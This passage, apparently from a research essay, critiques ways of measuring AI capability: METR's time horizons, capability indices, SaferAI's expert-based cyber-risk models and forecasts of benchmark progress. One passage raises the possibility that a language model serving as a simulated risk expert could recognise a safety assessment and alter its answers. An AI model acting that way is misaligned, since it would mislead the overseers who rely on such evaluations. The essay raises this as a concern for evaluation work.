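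Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for anyone who ties AI ability to a human quantity such as time:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability enough to describe the results?
3. Does the human quantity mean the same thing for every task, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does it predict how hard the tasks are for AI?
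5. Does it predict this evenly, so that equal steps on the scale are equal gains?

In their own analysis, they test whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so evenly, and they assume favourable answers to the other questions. For METR's tasks, the most doubtful of these assumptions is the one about measurement, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated lengths.

### Where human time predicts poorly

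Human time predicts AI success well on METR's own tasks, but not everywhere. In July 2025, METR examined other benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* It considered a time horizon meaningless if the slope of the success curve was below 0.25 for more than half of the AI systems. At that slope, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. The average slope on METR's own tasks is about 0.6.

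Questions about videos fell short of this. On a benchmark called Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is of little use as an estimate. METR tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real relationship between length and difficulty by running GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

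Video length is a poor substitute for human time, since a person can skip through an hour of film to answer one question. The video results are therefore better evidence against measuring difficulty by video length than against measuring it by human time. Price may also be a poor substitute for human time in SWE-Lancer, where the price of a freelance job didn't predict success. For that benchmark, METR suggests reporting the share of the available money an AI system earns instead of inventing a horizon in dollars.

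On the GPQA Diamond benchmark of science questions, those that took people longer were harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but the relationship was weak for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a system approaches a perfect score, its few remaining failures may come from faulty questions or gaps in its knowledge, which have little to do with how long a question takes people.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. The researchers had 41 language models complete examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 ratings of the replies from people with experience of the work. A reply counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

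Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If tasks of one length had a 60% success rate, tasks ten times as long had a rate of about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, the rate would have dropped to about 34%. The slope in their own data works out at 0.08 per doubling of task length, about a third of METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon. In roughly half of the 22 groups of occupations, they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Computer and mathematical work had a slope close to the average, so METR's focus on software doesn't fully explain the difference between the results.

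The raters estimated the human times, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the median error would need to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which seems too large. The way raters judged success may matter more. Each task had to fit into a written prompt, and the language models had to answer in at most 700 words. A rater may find it hard to tell whether such a short answer does the work of several days, whereas work that doesn't function fails METR's tests. If raters graded answers to long tasks more generously, the curve would look too flat.

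A flat curve also makes doubling times misleading. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. But when success hardly depends on length, a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the task length at which AI succeeds 50% or 60% of the time. With the slope from METR's data, the same yearly improvement would have given a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the rise in success rates, about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

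### Difficulty for AI is not difficulty for people

A conversion fitted to one kind of work can mislead when applied to another. METR found that time horizons for tasks on a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of screen tasks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If the ratio is 50, a screen task that takes a person 2 minutes is as hard for AI as a software task that takes 100 minutes. BRIDGE's conversion, which is based on METR's software tasks, would then estimate that the screen task takes a person 100 minutes.

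The error also affects the AI systems' scores. If a system later learns to click accurately and passes the task, it gets 100 minutes of credit for 2 minutes of work. Conversely, if AI systems have seen the answers to a set of long tasks, those tasks look easy and get short predicted times, so a system gets little credit for passing them.

It is partly circular to use AI results to set task times and then judge AI systems by those times. Liu and colleagues plot success rates against their predicted times and find that success falls as the times get longer. On benchmarks without human times, this is almost guaranteed, because a predicted time is just latent difficulty converted into units of time, and tasks were rated as difficult because AI systems failed them. Estimating difficulty from one group of AI systems and judging a different group would stop the same chance results from affecting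 both the difficulty estimates and the judgements. But it wouldn't help much if both groups had the same strengths and weaknesses, as systems trained on similar data often do.

Liu and colleagues also found that the horizon of the best AI systems doubled about every 6 months, and they present this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is partly independent because most of the AI results come from other benchmarks, and many come from systems that METR's data didn't include. But the number that converts difficulty into time, 2.26, comes from METR's human times. If those times exaggerate the differences between short and long tasks, both trends will be too fast. Liu and colleagues also start from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially when they argue for a straight line, although the good fit on METR's tasks supports the line separately.

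The two methods disagree more about how long the horizons are. BRIDGE estimates a horizon of about 2 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best AI system in its data, which is less than half of METR's estimate. BRIDGE's only results for that system come from SWE-bench Verified.

Item response theory gives the least information about difficulty for the tasks where human times are most scarce. In the table of six tasks, every system failed task 6, so a difficulty just above D's ability fits the results almost as well as one far above it. The same is true in reverse of task 1, which every system passed. Nguyen and Fithian's approach can still estimate the difficulty of an unsolved task because it starts from the task's human time, but the estimate then depends mostly on that time. For a month-long project that no AI system has completed, the estimate would depend mostly on an expert's guess at how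 long the project would take a human.

AI results are still useful to benchmark builders for tasks that some systems pass and others fail. If a task labelled 15 minutes is as hard for AI as the typical 4-hour task, someone should check whether the label is wrong or the task is broken. Timing people on a random sample of tasks from each new benchmark would show whether a conversion fitted on other benchmarks still holds.

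### An index without human units

The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places the abilities of AI systems and the difficulties of whole benchmarks on a single scale. The method doesn't require timing people on the tasks, so the index can combine many more benchmarks than METR's measure, including ones where human time predicts AI success poorly.

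Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. But a score of 140 has no meaning by itself, and nobody can tell from it what work an AI system could take over.

When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The conversion is loose, since it implies four doublings between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whereas METR's original task set shows 2.3 to 2.9, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same progress also looks different on the two measures, because a steady rise of 10 index points a year would correspond to a time horizon that quadruples every year.

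Methods that don't use human time still depend on the choice of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues note that their method ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, while Epoch AI's ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. They suspect the rankings differed because the two data sets included different benchmarks.

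## What a benchmark score means in practice, according to experts

A time horizon measures how much work an AI system can do, but not what would happen if a criminal used it. AI developers' safety policies mostly avoid that question. Developers set a level of capability, such as a score on a hacking test, and promise certain safeguards once an AI system reaches it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that such a threshold doesn't show how large the risk is or how far the safeguards reduce it. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that tries to quantify AI risks, and they have to ask experts for most of the numbers.

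### From a benchmark task to a probability

SaferAI's method borrows from the nuclear industry, which has long estimated the chance of a rare accident by splitting the accident into smaller events. The researchers describe one scenario, with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. They split the scenario's yearly damage into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the chance of success, they list the steps an attacker must complete and give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps worked.

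Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt requires three steps with success chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. The chance of completing all three is 2%, so ten of the 500 attempts succeed. If each success causes $200,000 in damage, the yearly total is $2 million.

These figures describe a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, and SaferAI takes them from past incidents where it can. The researchers then show experts a benchmark task and ask what each figure would become if attackers had an AI system that could solve this task but nothing harder. If the experts raise the figure for the third step from 10% to 15%, the yearly damage rises to $3 million. The researchers repeat the question with easier and harder tasks to get a curve that converts a benchmark result into an amount of damage.

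Experts often find narrow questions easier to answer than broad ones, and splitting a scenario into steps shows which step they disagree about. But the list of steps may leave out a route that attackers would use, whereas an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for it without naming it. Splitting has the same weakness in estimates of working time. Errors also multiply, so if experts put each of ten factors 10% too high, the product will be about 2.6 times the correct value.

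SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice wrong probabilities for a world without AI. It gave a security expert twelve probabilities to check, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is some reason to trust that reviewer, but deliberately false figures are probably easier to spot than honest mistakes.

### The Cybench workshop

In early 2025, Murray and colleagues ran a pilot covering a single step, in which a criminal group tries to produce working malware after getting into a large company's systems. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts then considered five exercises from the hacking benchmark Cybench, in order of first-solve time. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

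Nine experts took part and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misread it, which left seven people's estimates for the first two exercises and five for the rest. The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the averages of their final estimates, calculated from the published answers:

| First-solve time of the hardest exercise solved | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
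|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

None of the five experts gave the average shown in the last row. Three said 70%, 70% and 75%, and two said 38%. Group A thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so an AI system that solves difficult exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, whereas real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well anyway. Both groups accepted the benchmark result but disagreed about what it implies,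 and running more exercises of the same kind would not settle that disagreement.

After discussion, the experts within each group agreed more closely, but the two groups were further apart. For the 244-minute exercise, Group A's experts privately estimated 40%, 55% and 60%, then settled on 55%, 60% and 60% after talking. Group B's estimates hardly changed, so the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Some of the difference may have been there from the start, since two of Group B's three members gave the lowest private estimates for the first exercise. With so few people, it's impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from that of who happened to be in each group. A single group would probably have reported much closer agreement, on whichever view its members had reached through discussion.

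### The supplied baseline and the short time

The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in a separate study. Supplying it was reasonable, because experts with different ideas about criminals' present abilities would otherwise have given estimates that weren't comparable. But it may also have anchored their answers. Every final estimate for the easiest exercise lies between 25.5% and 30%. This could be because a very easy exercise is no sign of useful help, or because the experts started at 25% and stopped adjusting too soon. Giving some experts a baseline of 10% and others 40% would show how much the baseline affects their estimates.

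A reader who doubts the 25% baseline can roughly adjust the estimates using odds. For the hardest exercise, Group B's answer implies that AI help multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, and Group A's implies a factor of about 7.6. With a baseline of 10%, these factors give chances of 17% and 46%. The calculation assumes that AI help changes the odds by the same factor whatever the baseline, which no one has checked.

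Some participants also said they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. But Group A's average estimate fell slightly from the second exercise to the third, even though the third took the fastest human team about three times as long. One member of the group thought the third exercise was more tedious than creative, and another suspected that its first-solve time was a misleading guide to its difficulty.

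The experts had 15 minutes for each exercise, including the discussion. They worked from summaries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had helped to write and one of Cybench's creators had checked. They asked how good the company's defences were, how well the criminals could use AI, and how long they had. They also weren't sure whether the AI system had to solve the exercise every time or only once. An expert who assumed weak defences and a reliable AI system was answering a different question from one who assumed the opposite, so part of the spread in the answers may come from these assumptions rather than from the benchmark.

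The figure of 30% to 35% is now only of historical interest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025 and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60% later that year. AI systems have since scored far higher. The estimates that matter today are therefore those for the hardest exercises, where the two groups disagreed most and only five people answered.

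### SaferAI's nine risk models

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the method from one step to nine complete scenarios, from simple fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. It also fixed some of the pilot's questions. An AI system now counted as able to solve a task if it succeeded more than nine times out of ten, and the experts were to assume it could also solve all easier tasks and would mostly fail at harder ones. Real AI systems often fail an easy task after passing a hard one, but the assumption lets an expert consider one task instead of a long list of passes and failures.

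The experts also had far more time. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, with ten factors to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore had to produce 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after a discussion. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

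The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and a number of attackers has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability.

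The experts' ranges were an uneven guide to their uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure of it, so ranges ought to be wider for the outlying estimates. SaferAI calculated the correlation between the two for each expert, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. (An expert who is far from the group may of course be the one who is right.)

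To get a total for the scenario, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It does this many times with different experts. Each total uses only one expert's values because some experts think AI helps attackers at every step and others think it hardly helps at any. Mixing their answers would cancel these differences and make the total look more certain than it is.

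The benchmarks don't cover all the steps. SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench, which tests AI systems on 40 flaws from real software, and neither measures how well an AI system can deceive people. Krys, one of the project's researchers, acknowledged in an online discussion that some experts had considered the task they were shown not really relevant to the step they had to estimate. In that case the expert has to infer general ability from an unrelated result, and could probably do better with a full description of what a particular AI system can do. But the experts would then have to start again with every new system.

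### Language models in place of experts

Asking people about all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so SaferAI used simulated experts for most of them. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security specialists with different backgrounds and had it answer as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI had first put its simulated experts through four tests:

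| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Can they tell from a description how long a Cybench exercise took the fastest team? | They picked up some of the differences in difficulty |
| Do they expect more help for attackers from an AI system that solves harder tasks? | Yes, in general |
| Do their estimates move the right way when the attacker is more skilled or the target better defended? | Yes |
| Do they agree with human experts? | They followed one of two human groups closely |

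Only the first test compares the answers with measured data. An estimator could pass the second and third tests while putting every probability at twice its true value, because those tests check the direction of a change and not its size. The fourth can't show much either, because it uses two groups that disagree, and an estimator that agrees with one contradicts the other. SaferAI also took AI systems with known results on both Cybench and BountyBench, and found that the simulated experts' estimates from the two benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the language model's estimates are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

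The ransomware scenario allows a more demanding comparison because nine people had estimated the same factors. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

Smaller differences in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage can produce such a large difference in the total, because the three are multiplied together. If each were half as large, the total would be an eighth as large, and if each were 70% lower, the total would be about one thirty-seventh as large. Two sets of estimates can therefore agree well on the probabilities and still differ greatly in the total. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the totals for the other eight scenarios are probably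 too low as well, but there is no evidence that they are.

The simulated experts also sometimes expected less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have been responding to how relevant each task was to the step. It's also possible that the official order of difficulty was wrong. For BountyBench, language models produced that order, and a human expert checked only part of it.

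In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk models' estimate of yearly damage is higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and presents them as a starting point for argument. That caution seems right, particularly for the eight scenarios in which no group of people estimated AI's effect.

### A second test of simulated panels

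Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts more thoroughly. (Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber report, so the study is not wholly independent.) They showed panels of five simulated experts all but one of the scores of various AI systems on a hacking benchmark and asked them to estimate the missing score. On three benchmarks, the two strongest language models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

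The accuracy of the language models' estimates depended on having the names of the AI systems being tested. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the names of the systems and benchmarks with neutral labels, the correlation between estimates and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Revealing the names of the AI systems restored most of the correlation, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. So the language models were using rough information about how strong the various AI systems were to place a missing score among the others. This is useful, but predicting one score from nineteen similar ones is very different from predicting what criminals would do with the system.

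Lorenz and Fritz also put the Cybench workshop's questions to their simulated panels. The workshop's two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of those from Group A, which expected more help for attackers, and Claude Opus 4.1's were mostly higher still. SaferAI's simulated experts had given estimates closer to those of the more conservative participants. Whether a simulated panel is closer to Group A or Group B seems to depend on the language model and the instructions, and neither result can settle the disagreement between the humans.

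A panel of five simulated experts is also closer to one expert asked five times than to five separate experts. On questions from the ransomware scenario, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the panel saw a summary of its members' views, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between language models fell only to 4.4. Comparing first-round estimates from several language models therefore gives a better measure of how uncertain the answer is.

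The clearest advantage of simulated experts is that researchers can question them again at almost no cost. The information sheet for one ransomware question said that 30% of victims pay, and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five members of each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the panels' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Researchers could use simulated panels to find ambiguous wording before they take up a month of human experts' time, even if the panels' numbers are wrong.

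### Doubts among the specialists

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 specialists in AI risk modelling raised many doubts about methods like this one. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so these doubts come largely from people who want the approach to succeed.

The participants regarded benchmarks as evidence that an ability exists, but not of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Experts have to estimate the likelihood and harm themselves, and Jackson and colleagues warn that relying on them too heavily shifts the uncertainty into personal judgement without reducing it. They want evaluations that resemble real attacks more closely, so that experts have less to infer. The researchers who ran the pilot had reached the same view after their two groups disagreed.

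Using simulated experts is also circular, because the same kind of system both estimates the danger and causes it. Language models repeat the biases of the text they learned from, and a more capable one might recognise that it is being assessed for safety and alter its answers. Jackson and colleagues don't claim that this has happened. They would still use simulated experts, but alongside human ones and with much better validation. They add that officials may distrust a language model's estimate even if it is as accurate as a person's.

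Every version of the method is hard to validate. An insurer can compare a flood forecast with later floods, but the worst AI-assisted attacks have not occurred, and the method is meant to help prevent them. Ordinary cybercrime offers a partial check. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures barely change, something in the model is wrong. This check will get harder, because incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI, and as AI spreads there will be fewer attacks without it to compare against.

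Nine scenarios cover only part of what attackers might do, so their total is more like a minimum than a full estimate. A minimum can be enough to justify a safeguard, but it can't show that an AI system is safe to release. Comparisons between safeguards depend less on the choice of scenarios than totals do. Two risk models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still show the same safeguard preventing the most harm, which may be enough to decide where to spend money.

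### When the condition has already come true

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the risk if AI systems reached a certain benchmark result. AI systems had already reached that result.

Once AI reaches the stated result, the experts' conditional estimate doesn't necessarily become their estimate of the present risk. Suppose an expert puts some yearly risk at 1% now and at 3% once AI reaches the result, which the expert believes is ten years away. The 3% may also reflect everything else the expert imagines ten years of progress would bring. If the expert then learns that AI has already reached the result, they could accept that the risk is 3%, or they could decide that the test was easier than it looked and is weaker evidence of real danger, and settle on 1.5%. Both responses are reasonable, and the original answers don't show which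 one the experts would choose. The researchers would have to tell them about the result and ask again.

The Cybench estimates have the same problem. In early 2025, no AI system could solve the hardest exercises, so experts had to imagine one and could assume whatever they liked about its other abilities. AI systems have since far surpassed the results of that time, so experts could now judge a real system with known strengths and weaknesses.

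### Asking the developer's own staff

AI developers also need judgement when their benchmarks saturate, because they can no longer use the tests to show that a new system is below a dangerous level of ability. They can build harder tests, which takes time, or ask the people who work with the system every day. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff and reports the results in its 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with new AI systems.

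The company's staff have seen the AI system attempt long, untidy work that no benchmark contains, and they know how a colleague would have handled the same assignment. This experience is much closer to the question than a hacking exercise is to a real attack. But staff also have an interest in the answer, because their income and reputation are tied to the company, and a finding that the system has crossed a threshold could delay a release or require costly safeguards. That could lead them to underrate the system, while enthusiasm for their own product could equally lead them to overrate it, so the direction of their bias is unclear.

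Small samples add to the problem. If a developer asked 15 employees whether an AI system could do a junior colleague's job and all 15 said no, as many as 18% of the whole staff could still think that it can, at the 95% confidence level. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it would still measure only what employees believe. The 16 developers in METR's trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and asking more people with the same impression would not have corrected the error.

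A developer could make such a survey more informative by setting the wording and threshold before anyone uses the system and publishing every answer. If it checks whether respondents understood the question, it should do so regardless of how they answered, since checking only the inconvenient answers would bias the result. It could also have outsiders judge a sample of the same work without knowing whether a person or an AI system did it, as METR did with the maintainers who reviewed patches.

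## Expert forecasts of AI performance compared with the results

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts of cybercrime. An analyst can make them by fitting a line to past scores and extending it to the date in question, or by asking experts what the score will be. The two methods overlap in practice, since most experts look at past scores and an analyst fitting a line has to judge where it should start.

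Expert forecasts and extended benchmark trends can be compared fairly only if both are made for the same question on the same day, before anyone knows the result, and both include probabilities. To get probabilities from a trend line, the analyst has to put a range around it, for instance by checking how far earlier extensions of the same line missed. Both can then be scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they really believe. One such rule gives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to what happened, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. If a forecaster gives only a median, the absolute error is a proper penalty.

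### What the panels expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to reach:

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
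|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average penalty, −ln p | 1.25 | 2.20 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were less accurate. The three surprises probably had much the same cause, a general improvement in language models, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one would be. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill evidently didn't give them an advantage on AI.

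The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel called LEAP, which had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In late 2025 the Institute asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter.

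That set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a reader's comment under the Institute's post, the best four AI systems had each solved one when the panel answered, so the median expert in effect expected one more solved problem by the end of 2026. Luck may have helped GPT-5.2. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best of several such systems would do so more often. But the experts were forecasting the best score, luck included, so the median was still much too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems.

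Todd, a panel member, also graded his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Three of the five results fell within his forecast ranges, and his other two forecasts were far too low.

A different group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, an outreach project, around the start of 2025. These are its benchmark results:

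| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Even so, someone who assumed no further progress after o3 would have missed by 30 points on average. The ranges were good too. Across the five benchmarks, the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, a far better record than software professionals have for their own projects. (Fewer than half of the respondents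 gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones.)

The AI Digest found most of its respondents through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts may have been accurate because they follow AI closely, or because they expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast. The evidence slightly favours the first explanation, since respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later.

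### What a trend line would have predicted

METR's time horizon allows a rough comparison between experts and trend lines. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The doubling times that METR had published in January give three possible trend lines from that point:

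| Method | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2019, doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Trend since 2023, doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Trend since 2024, doubling every 89 days | 11 hours |

The panel medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert's forecast would be right only if the record grew by just another 10% in almost eight months.

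It probably grew much more. By November, the best AI systems reportedly had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take people about a working week. If their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, as with earlier systems, they would be 7 to 10 hours. This check is weak because it relies on METR's new long tasks, and the times people need for those tasks are mostly estimates. If it is roughly right, either of the two faster trend lines would have given a more accurate forecast than the panel, but the line through the whole record would have been hardly any better than the panel. Todd predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

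The trend line's advantage therefore depends on choosing the right starting year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests this choice by fitting several curves to part of the record and scoring them on data left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, including METR's horizon and Epoch AI's own index, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted best. The test compares trend lines with each other, not with experts, and it can't show that an analyst would have recognised the acceleration in time. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the slower one.

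A trend line also needs a suitable scale. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On a scale of log odds, where the odds are successes divided by failures, both steps roughly double the odds, while a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.2. A straight line on this scale, converted back to percentages, flattens as the score nears 100%. Experts who think in percentage points will tend to expect too little progress on a benchmark with a very low score.

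Some experts seem not to have used a trend. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, which were the survey's least accurate for any benchmark. Many respondents said that the exercises looked hard, without extending the existing trend. Others thought that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which a trend line would not reflect. This was reasonable to consider, but it made the forecasts worse.

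Forecasts based on trend lines can also be badly wrong. The blog Astral Codex Ten says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. That looks about right, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports rough equality on its own benchmark. But another series would have given the opposite forecast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores of teams of AI systems against professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, where zero means equality. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the scores were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A line through those four points shows the humans' lead growing, but the next two scores, in spring and summer 2026, were −1.25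 and −0.26.

### The AI Futures Project's mixed forecast

Most forecasts of what AI will do at work combine a trend with judgement. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. It defines that arrival as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its original forecast, the group extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for an Automated Coder.

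Forecasting the arrival of an Automated Coder from time horizons requires three main inputs. METR measures the current horizon. Forecasters judge what horizon an Automated Coder needs and how fast the horizon is doubling, including whether the doublings will get quicker. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based partly on METR's new data. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

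A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from 1.5 hours to three years takes 12 doublings, and going to one year takes 10.4. In a simplified calculation with a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's old inputs give late 2031 and his new ones give autumn 2029. Lowering the requirement from three years to one accounts for only 6 to 9 months of this two-year shift. The shorter doubling time accounts for more because it applies to every remaining doubling.

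Both dates are later than Kokotajlo's own, mainly because he expects the doublings to get quicker. If the first doubling takes T months and each one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months.

With T at 4 months and 10.4 doublings to go from April 2026, this gives:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 18 | October 2027 |
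| 10% shorter | 27 | July 2028 |
| The same | 42 | Autumn 2029 |
| 10% longer | 68 | Late 2031 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by August 2029. The choice of required horizon then hardly matters, since a three-year horizon arrives only two months after a one-year horizon. The AI Futures Project's simulation ties the horizon to computing power and software improvements rather than directly to the calendar, but it depends on the same kind of assumption. Thomas Kwa of METR says this assumption alone can move the predicted date between 2028 and 2050, and the past record does little to narrow the assumption down.

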